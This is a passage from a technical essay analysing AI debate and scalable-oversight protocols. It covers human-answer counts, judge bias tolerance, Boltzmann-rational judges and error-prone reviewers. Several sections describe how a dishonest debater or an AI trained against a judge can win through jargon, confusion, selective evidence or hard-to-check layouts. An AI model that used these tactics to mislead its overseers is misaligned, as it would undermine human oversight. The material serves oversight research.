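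2. Alice gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of Bob, and Bob gets one from a separate copy of Alice. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part, so 0.62 and 0.75 give 0.37.
3. The entry becomes "yes" if the result is no larger than Alice's stated probability, and "no" otherwise.
4. Bob either lets the step stand or objects, which ends the debate.

If Bob objects, the verifier asks humans the disputed question r = 192 d² log 100 times. Alice loses if the share of yes answers differs from her stated probability by 1/(4d) or more, and otherwise she wins. If Bob never objects, the verifier takes the last entry as the verdict without consulting a human.

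The joint draw in step 2 prevents either debater from choosing the answers. If one number is truly random and the other comes from a copy that doesn't know it, the result is random too, so one honest debater is enough to make the draw fair.

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' caffeine example, Alice leaves a study out of the literature review because of a clear methodological flaw. She states a probability of 3/4 that a human would see such a flaw. Bob objects, and the question goes to human raters. Alice wins if the fraction who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

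The raters test Alice's figure, not her decision to leave the study out. If 90% of them see the flaw, Alice loses, although nearly all of them would have excluded the study too. If Bob had not objected, the draw would have kept the study in the review with probability 1/4. The protocol reproduces a review by people who disagree, including the chance that repeating the review would give a different result.

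### Where 3/5 and 2/5 come from

The theorem gives completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5, and the number of human answers grows in proportion to K². The proof depends on nested tolerances, which are easiest to follow for K = 1, where d = 150 and 1/d is two thirds of a percentage point.

An honest Alice samples her own predictions of the human's answers until her stated probability is almost certainly within 1/(8d), or 0.08 points, of the true one. If Bob objects anyway, the verifier's estimate is also within 0.08 points of the truth with probability at least 49/50. The two estimates then differ by less than 1/(4d), or 0.17 points, and Alice wins. Objecting when the draws are going against him therefore gives Bob at most a 1-in-50 chance of winning.

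An honest Bob makes his own estimate and objects if Alice's figure differs from it by at least 1/(2d), or 0.33 points. If her figure is half a point or more from the truth, he almost certainly objects, and the verifier almost certainly rejects the claim. If it is less than a quarter of a point off, he almost certainly doesn't object. Between a quarter and half a point, he may do either with little harm to himself, because he wins at least 49 times in 50 if he objects, and the figure is within 1/d of the truth if he doesn't.

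So a debate without an objection amounts to a run of M with a slightly different judge, whose probabilities are all within 1/d of the real ones. Because M is K-Lipschitz, its chance of accepting moves by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150. For a true claim, the proof also allows a 1-in-50 chance that one of Alice's estimates is too far off, and another that the verifier's sample misleads after an objection. The claim therefore wins with a probability of at least

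(2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)² ≈ 0.634,

which Brown-Cohen and colleagues round down to 3/5. For a false claim, the corresponding sum is 1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50, which is exactly 2/5. Most of the risk was there before the debate began, since M itself may reach the wrong conclusion almost a third of the time.

Alice's reports can vary slightly within these tolerances while her chance of winning stays almost the same, as Holland and colleagues prove.

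The proof replaces Alice's reports with a single nearby judge, so it must treat each repetition of a question as a separate question, though the printed version doesn't spell this out. One way is to include the transcript so far in the question's text, for instance. Suppose M asks one 50–50 question a million times and accepts if the first half produces at least 250 more yeses than the second. That happens about 31% of the time, so the claim that M accepts is false. If the repetitions count as one question, the judge's bias is the same throughout and barely affects the comparison, so K appears small. But Alice could state 50.2% throughout the first half and 49.8% throughout the second. Bob would not challenge either figure, and she would win almost every time. Counting each repetition separately gives M a much larger K, which makes the tolerances smaller.

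### Twenty million answers to one question

For K = 1, and with natural logarithms, the verifier needs

r = 192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 19.9 million

human answers when Bob objects, all of them to the same question. This number doesn't depend on the length of the computation, which is the achievement of the theorem. But for the expense report, 20 million answers would be enough to carry out all 1,024 questions more than 19,000 times. The debate saves human effort only once M asks more than about 20 million questions, and only if K stays near 1.

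A larger K requires many more human answers. The caffeine review doesn't specify K, but if its only randomness came from consulting the human about 40 studies, K could be at most 40. With K = 40, the formula gives about 32 billion answers to settle one objection. Asking the human about all 40 studies takes 40 answers, or a few thousand if the reviewer asks about each study a hundred times to average out the randomness.

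Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not choose the constants to keep these numbers small. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true probability, gives the verifier the same accuracy with 32 d² ln 100 answers, a sixth as many. The 150 is also larger than necessary. With d = 20K, the same proof gives a completeness of about 0.59 and a soundness of about 0.44, which are still above and below 1/2, as required. Together, the two changes reduce 20 million answers to about 59,000 for K = 1. These figures are calculated directly from the printed proof, and a more careful analysis could surely reduce the number of answers further. The dependence on K² is harder to avoid by sampling, because measuring a probability near 50% to within about 1/K takes on the order of K² answers.

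For long enough computations, the theorem reduces the number of human answers needed only for instructions whose K grows more slowly than the square root of T. The majority vote over answers that are nearly coin tosses narrowly fails this condition. Its K is about 0.8 times the square root of the number of questions, so K² grows as fast as T and the saving disappears.

The honest debaters do more work than the verifier. Each needs 192 d² ln(100T) samples per step, or about 50 million for K = 1 and T = 1,024. These samples are the debaters' own predictions, so they take no human time.

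Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote the theorem in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, mainly to learn the language. The Lean version uses different constants, which they advise readers to trust when in doubt, so the figure of 20 million applies only to the protocol as printed. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the description that accompanies the code, explains that the formal proof covers correctness, leaves out memory and measures time only by the number of questions to the oracle. The proof also applies the Lipschitz condition to one input at a time, which makes the theorem slightly stronger.

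*Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) gives the core of the code. The code has the same structure as the printed protocol, but a coin built into the rules replaces the joint draw, and Bob accepts or rejects Alice's probability before the coin is flipped. The announcement gave both completeness and soundness as 3/5, which puzzled one reader. Irving explained that both are probabilities of success and only need to exceed 1/2. A soundness of 3/5 therefore means that an honest Bob defeats a false claim with probability at least 3/5, so the protocol accepts a false claim with probability at most 2/5.

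### A judge who leans slightly one way

The theorem takes the judge's probabilities as given, including any bias in them. The Lipschitz condition makes it possible to calculate how much bias M can tolerate, although the following calculation is not a published theorem.

Let O* be a judge with the right probabilities, and suppose that with O* the instructions M accept true claims with a probability above 2/3 and false ones with a probability below 1/3. The actual judge, O, is off by at most δ on every question. If M is K-Lipschitz at O*, its chance of accepting moves by less than Kδ. A true claim therefore still gets more than 2/3 − Kδ, and a false one less than 1/3 + Kδ. Both stay on the right side of 1/2 as long as Kδ is at most 1/6, so M tolerates a uniform bias of

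δ ≤ 1/(6K).

This statement concerns only M. The debate theorem also requires the gap between 2/3 and 1/3 to hold with the actual judge, so it no longer covers a true claim whose acceptance probability a biased judge has lowered to 55%. If M is also K-Lipschitz at O, one can substitute the shifted probabilities into the last lines of the proof. The soundness bound then rises from 2/5 to at most 2/5 + Kδ, and the completeness bound falls from 0.634 by slightly less than Kδ. The protocol as published therefore keeps soundness below 1/2 and completeness above 1/2 if δ is below 1/(10K).

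For the expense report, the tolerance depends heavily on what M does with the answers:

| Instructions | K | Largest bias M tolerates, 1/(6K) | Human answers per objection, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about one random line | about 1 | 17 points | 20 million |
| Follow the majority over all lines, each answer close to a coin toss | about 25 | 0.7 points | 12 billion |
| Look for any fraudulent line, asking three times about each | about 35 | 0.5 points | 24 billion |
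| Look for any fraudulent line, asking once about each | 1,024 | 0.016 points | 21 trillion |

In the last row, K grows with the length of the report. An owner who wrongly suspects an honest line once in 6,000 readings is already at the limit. For a report with a million lines, the limit is about one in six million, which requires more consistency than any human judge has.

The same calculation applies to random slips. If the owner misreads one reading in ten, every probability can shift by up to ten points from its value for an owner who never misreads. When K is above about 1.7, this shift can push M's chance of accepting to the wrong side of 1/2, and rerunning the whole debate would not correct that.

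Repetition inside M does help. If M repeats its query about each line 13 times and takes the majority answer, the error rate per line falls from 10% to about 0.01%, which is below the limit in the last row. A developer who expects random slips should write the repetition into the instructions, where it takes little human time, rather than rely only on rerunning the debate.

A bias that leaves the right answer more likely than the wrong one becomes harmless in the same way. But the bound on δ has to hold for every question, including the one that Bob or Alice would most like the judge to see. For the owner who always misreads the German hotel's receipt, the probability on that line is off by 100 percentage points, so δ = 1 and the bound gives no protection.

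## The Boltzmann-rational judge

A stochastic oracle has a separate probability of answering "yes" to each question, and those probabilities need not depend on how hard the question is. A person comparing a strong argument with a weak one, however, will nearly always pick the strong one, and most mistakes happen when the two are close. Economists and psychologists have a standard formula for this pattern of choice, the Boltzmann-rational model. Unlike the oracle model, it also allows for a debater who makes a bad argument look good.

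### From close calls to clear ones

Suppose line 850 of the expense report is a €900 trip to Lisbon. Alice argues that it was a holiday and cites the employee's calendar. Bob argues that it was a business trip. The owner reads both arguments and picks one. A Boltzmann-rational judge picks Alice's with probability

P(Alice) = σ(β(u_A − u_B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here u_A and u_B are the quality the judge perceives in each argument, and β measures how reliably the judge acts on the difference. At β = 0, the judge picks either argument with equal probability. As β grows without limit, the probability that the judge picks the argument that looks better approaches 1. Between these extremes, Alice's chance of winning follows an S-shaped curve in β(u_A − u_B). She wins 62% of the time when this product is 0.5, 73% at 1, 88% at 2 and 98% at 4. Because only the product matters, a β of 3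 can't be interpreted without knowing the units of quality.

The formula has several origins. Bradley and Terry used it in 1952 to rank items from paired comparisons, and chess ratings use the same curve. Economists call it logit choice and derive it by adding a particular kind of random noise to the value of each option. In 1995 McKelvey and Palfrey brought it into game theory as quantal response. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the general version for AI systems that learn what people want from their behavior. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(β × reward), and with two options this reduces to the curve above. The paper also justifies the formula by showing that, of all the ways a person could choose options that are on average within ε of the best one, it is the most random, so it adds no further assumptions about the person.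 A larger ε means a lower β.

The logistic model differs from the stochastic oracle mainly in what counts as true. In the oracle model, the owner's answers define the truth, and 62% is too close to 50% to make Alice's claim either true or false. In the logistic model, Alice's argument can be better by a standard independent of the judge, and 62% is how often a fallible judge picks it.

For a fixed pair of arguments, the logistic judge is equivalent to a stochastic oracle that receives both arguments as part of the question and returns "Alice" with a fixed probability. But the debaters write the arguments, so they have some control over that probability.

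### When the judge is only noisy

Assume for now that the judge perceives quality correctly, and that an honest debater can always produce an argument at least Δ better than the opponent's. Substituting into the formula gives completeness c = σ(βΔ) and soundness s = 1 − σ(βΔ). This is a direct calculation, not a published theorem. For βΔ = 0.5, c is 62% and s is 38%, close to the 3/5 and 2/5 in the stochastic-oracle theorem.

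Lowering β shrinks the honest side's advantage but never reverses it, because σ(βΔ) stays above 1/2 as long as β is positive. A majority vote among enough independent judges can make up for the noise. Reaching 99% accuracy takes about 85 judges at βΔ = 0.5, about 345 at 0.25 and about 2,200 at 0.1.

Noise also doesn't change the debaters' incentives, because a debater's chance of winning always rises with the perceived gap in their favor. If the debaters take turns and see each other's moves, and the judge perceives the same arguments the same way each time, the best move at β = 10 is also the best move at β = 0.1. A system trained on a noisy judge's rulings gets a weaker signal and needs more rulings to learn from it, but the signal still favors the same moves.

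All this depends on Δ being positive. The formula assumes this, but *Confirmation bias* (2025) treats it as a condition that debate must meet.

### When presentation counts

Now suppose Bob writes in the language of tax law, and the owner takes jargon for expertise. This makes Bob's argument look better by an amount b without improving it. The perceived gap is Δ − b, and Alice wins with probability

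P(Alice) = σ(β(Δ − b)).

Once the bias b exceeds Δ, the better side is more likely to lose than win. With β = 1, Δ = 0.5 and b = 1, Alice's chance of winning falls from 62% to 38%, and the majority of 101 judges who share the bias is right about 0.6% of the time.

| β | One unbiased judge is right | Majority of 101 unbiased judges | One biased judge is right | Majority of 101 biased judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
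| 0.2 | 52% | 69% | 48% | 31% |
| 1 | 62% | 99.4% | 38% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 88% | over 99.99% | 12% | under 0.01% |

(Δ = 0.5 throughout, and b = 1 for the biased judges.)

In the two right-hand columns, a higher β leads to more mistakes because the judge acts more reliably on a mistaken impression. Training judges to be consistent, or paying them to concentrate, can therefore increase errors if it leaves the bias in place.

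A minority of biased judges can change a large panel's verdict. Suppose some judges are so impressed by jargon that b = 3, and the others are unbiased. Each biased judge then sides with Alice only about 8% of the time, and if biased judges make up more than about 22% of the panel, the majority sides with Bob. Opposing biases do less harm. If jargon attracts some judges and repels others to the same degree, the effects tend to cancel, and the panel behaves much like one with a lower β.

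Alice can write in jargon too. The formula uses only the difference between how well the two sides present their cases, so b is zero if they are equally good at it, and a panel's love of jargon then does no harm. The danger is that Bob, who is lying, has more freedom to shape his account of the Lisbon trip for effect, at least where the owner cannot check it, while Alice's account has to fit the calendar.

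In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) fitted a version of this model to human verdicts on AI debates. Their logistic curve has one term for how the two sides compare without manipulation and another whose sign depends on which side used a rhetorical trick. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points on average. If the sides were otherwise evenly matched, that would put βb at about 0.35, enough to cancel a modest advantage in quality.

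A related result comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers train a system on people's comparisons of its outputs. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) considers a person who sees only part of what the system did, forms a belief about the rest, and makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on that belief. Standard RLHF treats the choices as though the person had seen everything. Even with unlimited comparisons, it then favours the behaviour that looks best to the person, which may not be the best behaviour. This model has no second debater to point out what the person missed.

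### What formal work assumes about the judge

No published theorem seems to establish completeness and soundness for debate with a logistic judge.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocols, whose guarantees cover an oracle rather than a Boltzmann-rational judge, leave less room for b. The person answers a question that M has composed and need not read the debaters' speeches, so rhetoric has fewer ways to influence the answer. It can still do so through material that M passes along, such as a contract Alice drafted. In Irving and colleagues' original proposal, the judge reads the whole debate, so the protocol does not restrict b.

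Several formal papers come near the logistic judge without proving such a theorem.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model a judge who makes no random errors. The judge starts with correct probabilities for every possible state of the world and updates them correctly on each fact, but hears only 2N facts, N from each debater. The debaters can choose which facts to reveal but can't lie about them, and the judge ignores that they choose strategically. Each debater answers with a number between 0 and 1 and does better the closer it is to the judge's final belief.

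If the answer depends on at most N facts, either debater can reveal them all, and optimal play leads to the truth. But for some questions that depend on N + 1 facts, the average error is 1/2, no better than always answering "50%". Suppose the question is whether the number of forged receipts in a pile is odd, and the judge gives each receipt an even chance of being forged. The judge stays at 50% until the debaters have shown every receipt. Or suppose the question is whether all ten receipts in a pile are genuine, and they are. After Alice has shown five of them, the judge puts the chance at 1 in 32, and Bob only has to use his turns on something other than the remaining receipts.

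The logistic curve does appear in one special case, where the facts are independent pieces of evidence. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and σ converts them back into a probability. In this case, the judge's final log-odds equal the starting log-odds, plus the weight of Alice's N best facts, minus the weight of Bob's. If the judge starts at even odds and the weights are 2.0 and 1.5, the judge ends up 62% confident in Alice's side. The Lisbon example uses the same numbers, but there 62% is how often the logistic judge sides with Alice, not the judge's degree of belief.

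Kovařík and Carey leave biased judges to future work and suggest modelling them with a wrong starting belief. In the special case, a starting belief that is off by 1 in log-odds towards Bob's side turns 62% into 38%, as b = 1 does. The debaters cannot make this bias larger, so it is milder than a weakness for jargon.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, use the logistic formula with any number of options and λ in place of β. A user consults several AI systems with different goals, then acts. In their example, a doctor consults systems that each favor a particular company's drugs. None shares the doctor's goal, but their biases toward particular drugs cancel out, so the average of their goals matches it. The theorem assumes that some weighted average of the systems' goals, plus a constant, comes within ε of the user's own. It also assumes that the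 user reports beliefs honestly during the conversation, draws the correct conclusions from what the systems write, and errs only in the final choice.

In equilibrium, the user then does nearly as well as someone who has all the systems' information. The shortfall is at most 2ε, plus a loss from noisy choice of at most ln(number of options)/λ, plus terms for how inaccurate the user's estimates remain after talking to a single helpful system. One of those terms, e^(4λη) − 1, where η is the inaccuracy, grows with λ. With two options and η = 0.001, this term and the loss from noise add up to 0.70 at λ = 1, 0.11 at λ = 13 and 0.50 at λ = 100, on a utility scale from 0 to 1. The proof requires the user to act similarly whichever system supplies the information, but a very decisive user (high λ) might switch options over a tiny difference. The growth with λ may be a limitation of the bound, and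 doesn't show that decisive users fare worse.

The bound is also loose in practice. For two options, the general result guarantees an inaccuracy of at most 0.1 with 99% probability only after about 600 trillion rounds of conversation.

In this model b is zero, because the user's beliefs are always correct given what the systems reveal. The systems can withhold information but cannot make the user misjudge what they reveal. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary debate either. Suppose two debaters care only about being picked, and the user gets 1 for picking the right one and 0 otherwise. The debaters' rewards don't depend on who is right, so any weighted average of them differs from the user's reward by at least 1/2 in some case. That makes 2ε at least 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Collina and colleagues say their model differs from debate mainly in the systems' motive, which is to influence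 what the user does rather than to be declared the winner.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) applies the curve to players instead of arguments. It gives each judge and debater an Elo rating, as in chess, and models the judge's chance of finding the right side as 1/(1 + 10^((D − J)/400)), where D is the debater's rating and J the judge's. This is the logistic formula with β ≈ 0.0058 per rating point, so a judge who is 400 points ahead succeeds 91% of the time. All the judges were language models available in early 2025. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, the judges' ratings rose with their general ability while the debaters' ratings stayed flat, which is encouraging. But the paper estimates that debate against a system 400 points above the first judge in general ability would succeed only 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin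 flip, even with the best number of intermediate overseers. It does not consider the possibility that some positions are easier to argue whether or not they are true, so its model has no counterpart to b.

*Rationality-Robust Information Design* (Feng, Ho and Tang, 2022) studies how a sender should decide what information to show a logistic chooser with two options. It identifies conditions under which the best strategy against a perfectly rational chooser is still optimal, or nearly so, against a noisy one, and looks for strategies that work when the sender doesn't know β. This suggests that judges can't count on their own unpredictability to protect them from a skilled debater.

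### Is the model any good?

The Boltzmann-rational model is useful because researchers can fit it to data. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) estimated Elo ratings from judges' choices and found that debaters rated higher when they argued for the correct answer than for the incorrect one. This advantage grew as the debaters became more persuasive, so the perceived gap between arguments favoured the truth on those questions. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) estimated ratings in the same way with a language model as judge. Stronger debaters improved the judge's accuracy on tasks where they could quote from a text it had not seen, but debaters differed little on tasks without such a text.

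The model also makes testable predictions. If argument A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A should beat C 88% of the time. It distinguishes a low β from a large b, two problems that a single accuracy figure combines.

We can estimate only the product β(Δ − b) from the judges' choices alone. If Alice wins 38% of the time, Bob may have had the better argument, or he may have had the worse one and written it up well. A rating fitted to such data measures persuasiveness, and calling it quality assumes away the problem that debate is supposed to solve. An experimenter needs questions with known answers to distinguish quality from persuasiveness, and should preferably try the same trick on both sides, as Liu and colleagues did.

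The other serious weakness is that β and b are fixed in the formula, while in a debate they depend on what the debaters do. If Bob has a 27% chance of winning, he can lower β by making the exchange so confusing that the owner gives up and guesses, which raises his chance towards 50%. Kovařík and Carey describe a similar tactic, in which the dishonest side keeps raising unlikely problems and the honest side must spend a turn answering each one. Confusion alone can't raise Bob's chance above 50%, but a bias in his favour, b, can, and a debater trained to win will work on presentation whenever that is easier than finding a better argument.

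Jeon and colleagues warn that a system that learns from people using a wrong model of them may do more harm than good. For debate, the riskiest error in the model is probably a wrong value of b. An evaluator can measure b when a debater uses jargon or any other known trick, but a debater trained against the judge for long enough may find new ones.

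## The judge who makes mistakes while checking

A logistic judge weighs two arguments as a whole, so the model sets no limit on how far good writing can sway the verdict. A reviewer can instead run a series of small checks and accept the claim only if enough of them pass. Zhang and colleagues work out what such a review guarantees when the reviewer sometimes gets a check wrong. As in the earlier conference schedule example, the reviewer questions a single AI system about a fixed claim whose truth doesn't depend on the reviewer's opinion.

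### From one check to a verdict

The reviewer has time for at most T rounds. In each round, the reviewer asks for some detail, the AI system supplies it, and the reviewer runs a check that ends in a pass or a fail. Three numbers describe a round:

- **q** is an upper limit on the chance that a correctly executed check passes a false claim, whatever the AI system answers. For an organiser who checks one of a schedule's 100 requirements at random, q is 0.99.
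- **c** is a lower limit on the chance that the reviewer executes the check correctly. The slip rate is 1 − c.
- **a** is a lower limit on the chance that an honest AI system answers adequately, meaning truthfully and with everything the check requires.

A false claim fails the check whenever the reviewer executes it correctly and it hits the problem, which happens with probability at least c(1 − q). The chance that a false claim passes is therefore at most

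q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

This assumes the worst case, in which a false claim passes whenever the judge botches the check. With q = 0.5 and c = 0.98, q̄ is 0.51.

The reviewer keeps a score that starts at 1. Each passed check divides the score by q̄, and a single failed check ends the review with a rejection. The reviewer accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest tolerable chance of accepting a false claim. For δ = 0.05, the threshold is 20. With q̄ = 0.51, the score after each pass is 1.96, 3.84, 7.54, 14.8 and 29.0, so the reviewer accepts after five passes. If time runs out first, the reviewer rejects the claim, even though it may be true.

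**The soundness theorem** guarantees that the reviewer accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever strategy the AI system uses. The score behaves like a gambler's money in a game that never favours the player. When the reviewer checks a false claim, a score of M rises to M/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise drops to zero, so on average it doesn't grow. A gambler who starts such a game with €1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching €20. If the chance were higher, stopping at €20 would leave the gambler with more than €1 on average. Mathematicians call this bound Ville's inequality. The rounds need not be independent, and the reviewer can choose questions based on earlier answers, as long as the limits on q and c hold in every round.

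**The completeness theorem** assumes an honest AI system. If the reviewer needs K passes to reach the threshold, and K is no more than T, the reviewer accepts a true claim with probability at least

a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × a_K c_K.

A true claim passes every check if every answer is adequate and the reviewer carries out every check correctly. The proof counts every other case as a rejection, although some mistakes would not cause one. With a = 1, c = 0.98 and five checks, a true claim therefore passes with probability at least 0.98⁵, or about 90%.

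### Why a longer review can be worse

Each additional check multiplies the bound on accepting a false claim by q̄ and the bound on accepting a true one by ac, so both bounds fall as the review gets longer. Soundness requires the first bound to be low enough, which sets a minimum number of checks, and completeness requires the second to stay high enough, which sets a maximum. Zhang and colleagues call the range of lengths that meet both requirements the "effective region".

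In their illustration, q is 0.20, a is 1 and the reviewer has time for 14 rounds. The reviewer's c starts at 0.985 and falls by 0.001 per round from fatigue. The targets are to accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones. A false claim could pass 21% of the time after one round, but only 4.5% of the time after two. The lower bound on the chance of accepting a true claim is 80.1% after 11 rounds and 78% after 12. The effective region therefore runs from 2 to 11 rounds.

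A reviewer who does all eleven checks accepts a false claim with probability at most about 5 in 100 million, but might reject one true claim in five. With only two checks, the reviewer meets the soundness target and still accepts a true claim with probability at least 97%.

Longer reviews have another drawback if the reviewer has a fixed amount of effort, because each check then gets less of it. In a version of the illustration that splits effort equally among the checks, raising the total from 20 to 180 arbitrary units extended the longest acceptable review from four checks to ten, while the shortest stayed at two.

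### One full check or five small ones

Breaking a review into small checks gives the reviewer more chances to slip, so it helps only if each small check is much easier than a full one. Zhang and colleagues give an example where it does. The AI system claims that C is the product of two 20 × 20 matrices, A and B, with all arithmetic modulo 101. The reviewer can multiply A by B and compare the result with C, or use Freivalds' 1977 check, which compares A(Bt) with Ct for a random column t of twenty zeros and ones.

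Suppose C is wrong in row 3, column 8. Changing the eighth entry of t from 0 to 1 then changes the third entry of A(Bt) − Ct, so that entry can be zero for at most one of the two values. A random t therefore exposes a wrong product at least half the time, which makes q = 0.5.

The targets are to accept at most 5% of false products and reject at most 10% of true ones.

| Review | Bound on accepting a false product | Bound on accepting a true product | Meets both targets? |
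|---|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | at most 0.062 | at least 0.938 | No |
| Five of Freivalds' checks | at most 0.033 | at least 0.911 | Yes |

A reviewer who did the full multiplication without slips would catch every wrong product, so the 0.062 for this check is the slip rate. Requiring the product to pass this check twice, with the same slip rate, would cut the bound on false products to 0.004 but lower the bound on true ones to 0.88, below the 0.90 target. (This calculation is not from the paper.) Five is the only number of small checks that works, because four leave the bound on false products at 0.065 and six bring the bound on true products below 0.90.

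These results depend on assumed values of c. Zhang and colleagues calculate c from the reviewer's effort, expertise and cognitive load, a measure of how much the reviewer has to read and keep in mind. They set the load at 0.20 for the full multiplication and between 0.010 and 0.014 for each small check. If the load of the full multiplication were 0.10, its bounds would be 0.034 and 0.966, and it would meet both targets too. The five small checks together have a 70% lower load than the full multiplication but require only 25% less arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues warn that counting operations doesn't establish how hard a check is for a person. So the example shows that splitting up a review can help, but we don't know whether it helps a real reviewer.

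The paper's simulations don't settle this either, because no humans took part. A second language model acted as the reviewer, with no prescribed checks or evidence threshold. Most of the runs come from an experiment in *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026). When Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended its answers to graduate-level science questions, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of the correct first answers and 15% of the wrong ones without revision. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, it accepted 25% of the correct ones and 32% of the wrong ones. Sedoc and colleagues expect such a reviewer to reject sound arguments and miss flawed ones when the subject is near the limit of its competence.

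### One conflict among 100 requirements

Freivalds' check catches a wrong product half the time. A random check of the schedule may catch a conflict only once in 100 tries, which makes even rare slips expensive. Suppose the organiser executes 99% of checks correctly, the AI system always answers adequately, and δ is 0.05. Then

q̄ = 1 − 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.9901,

so each pass raises the score by only 1%. To reach 20, the organiser needs ln 20 / −ln 0.9901 ≈ 301.1 passes, which means 302 in a row. The bound on accepting a conflict-free schedule is 0.99³⁰², or about 4.8%. The organiser could match these guarantees by ignoring the schedule and accepting one in twenty at random. Zhang and colleagues use c = 0.9 in their own version, which requires 332 passes and makes the completeness bound practically zero.

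An obvious response is to allow a few failures. But consider how often a check might fail. If the schedule has one conflict and slips always end in a pass, a check fails 0.99% of the time. If the schedule has no conflict and slips always end in a fail, a check fails 1% of the time. The good schedule can fail slightly more often than the bad one. However many checks the organiser runs, and however many failures the organiser allows, the rule may then accept the bad schedule at least as often as the good one. (This argument and the remaining calculations about the schedule follow from the definitions of q and c, but are not theorems in the paper.)

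Counting failures can work only if the slip rate is lower than the rate at which checks catch a false claim:

1 − c < c(1 − q).

With 100 requirements, c has to exceed 100/101, or about 99.01%, so the organiser's 99% just misses.

Barely meeting this condition isn't enough. When checks rarely catch anything, a review that rejects at the first failure needs about ln(1/δ)/(c(1 − q)) passes. The chance that a true claim survives them all is then at least about

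δ^(slip rate / catch rate), where the catch rate is c(1 − q).

If the two rates are equal, the judge accepts a true claim with probability δ. With δ = 0.05, accepting at least 80% of true claims requires a slip rate no more than about a thirteenth of the catch rate, and accepting 95% requires no more than about a fifty-eighth. At a 1% slip rate, the judge in the matrix review would still accept a correct product at least 95% of the time after five checks, but the same rate ruins the schedule review.

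Error rates in clerical work give a rough sense of how often a judge might make mistakes while checking. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled error rates per data field from studies published between 1978 and 2008. The table applies some of these rates to the schedule, although typing in a number is a different task from comparing two timetable entries.

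| Slip rate | Work with this error rate | Passes needed | Bound on accepting a true schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.57% | Extracting data from medical records | 320 | under one in a billion |
| 1% | (the assumption above) | 302 | 4.8% |
| 0.29% | One person typing in data | 299 | 42% |
| 0.14% | Two people typing in the same data | 299 | 66% |
| 0.01% | (none of those studied) | 299 | 97% |

Tolerating a few failed checks helps once slips are rare enough. At a slip rate of 0.1%, rejecting at the first failure gives a completeness bound of 74%. Allowing two failures in 630 checks raises the bound to 97% and still keeps the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, but takes about twice the work.

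Rechecking a failed requirement is much more efficient. If slips are independent, a real conflict shows up again 99% of the time, but a false alarm recurs only 1% of the time. An organiser who rejects the schedule only when the same requirement fails both times wrongly rejects a good schedule with probability 0.01% per check instead of 1%. The catch rate falls only from 0.99% to 0.98%. The organiser then needs 305 checks and accepts a good schedule at least 97% of the time. A rule that only counts failures can't achieve this because it doesn't use the information about which requirement failed.

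Drawing requirements at random is a poor method for a list of only 100. A judge who checks every requirement once, and rechecks each one that seems to fail, accepts a good schedule about 99% of the time and a bad one at most 2% of the time.

An opponent who points to the conflict, as Bob would in a debate, raises the catch rate from c/100 to c, so a single check is enough. With c = 0.99, the organiser would then err 1% of the time on both good and bad schedules. But the opponent also chooses what to dispute on a good schedule, and will look for the requirement the organiser is most likely to misread. The 1% error rate therefore holds for good schedules only if the organiser checks that requirement correctly 99% of the time.

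### When the AI system shapes the evidence

Zhang and colleagues require c to hold after every possible dialogue and against every AI system, including one that gives accurate answers in a form that is harder to check. They warn that a success rate averaged over people, rounds or tasks is not evidence that c holds in every case. For example, if a schedule has 100 requirements and one conflict, an organiser who passes every requirement without looking is right on 99 of them. The average suggests c = 0.99, even though this organiser never catches a conflict.

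Conscientious people make a milder form of this mistake. In visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in baggage scans, miss rates can rise from 10% to 30–40% when targets become rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people became much less willing to report a target when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change consistently. If the organiser missed the schedule's one conflict 35% of the time when it came up, the 302 checks would accept the bad schedule 14% of the time instead of 5%. The effect may not occur when people compare timetable entries, so these figures are a reason to measure misses separately, not an estimate of them.

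Planting known conflicts would provide such a measurement. It might also keep the organiser alert. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people were more willing to report targets after short blocks with many targets and feedback after each trial. But people who report targets more readily also tend to raise more false alarms, which reduce completeness.

The way an AI system lays out its reasoning also affects how well people check it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), participants identified the exact faulty step 85.2% of the time in the interactive iGraph format, compared with 66.1% in ordinary step-by-step text. If a bad layout lowered c to 0.66 in the matrix review, a wrong product could pass all five checks up to 13% of the time. Soundness tolerates some checking errors, since the bound stays below 5% until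 c falls to about 0.90.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 people evaluate solutions presented in six formats. Some of the solutions contained one planted error. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they found errors more reliably in plain step-by-step reasoning. The formats they preferred also led to more false alarms on correct solutions. A developer who lets reviewers choose their preferred format could therefore weaken both soundness and completeness.

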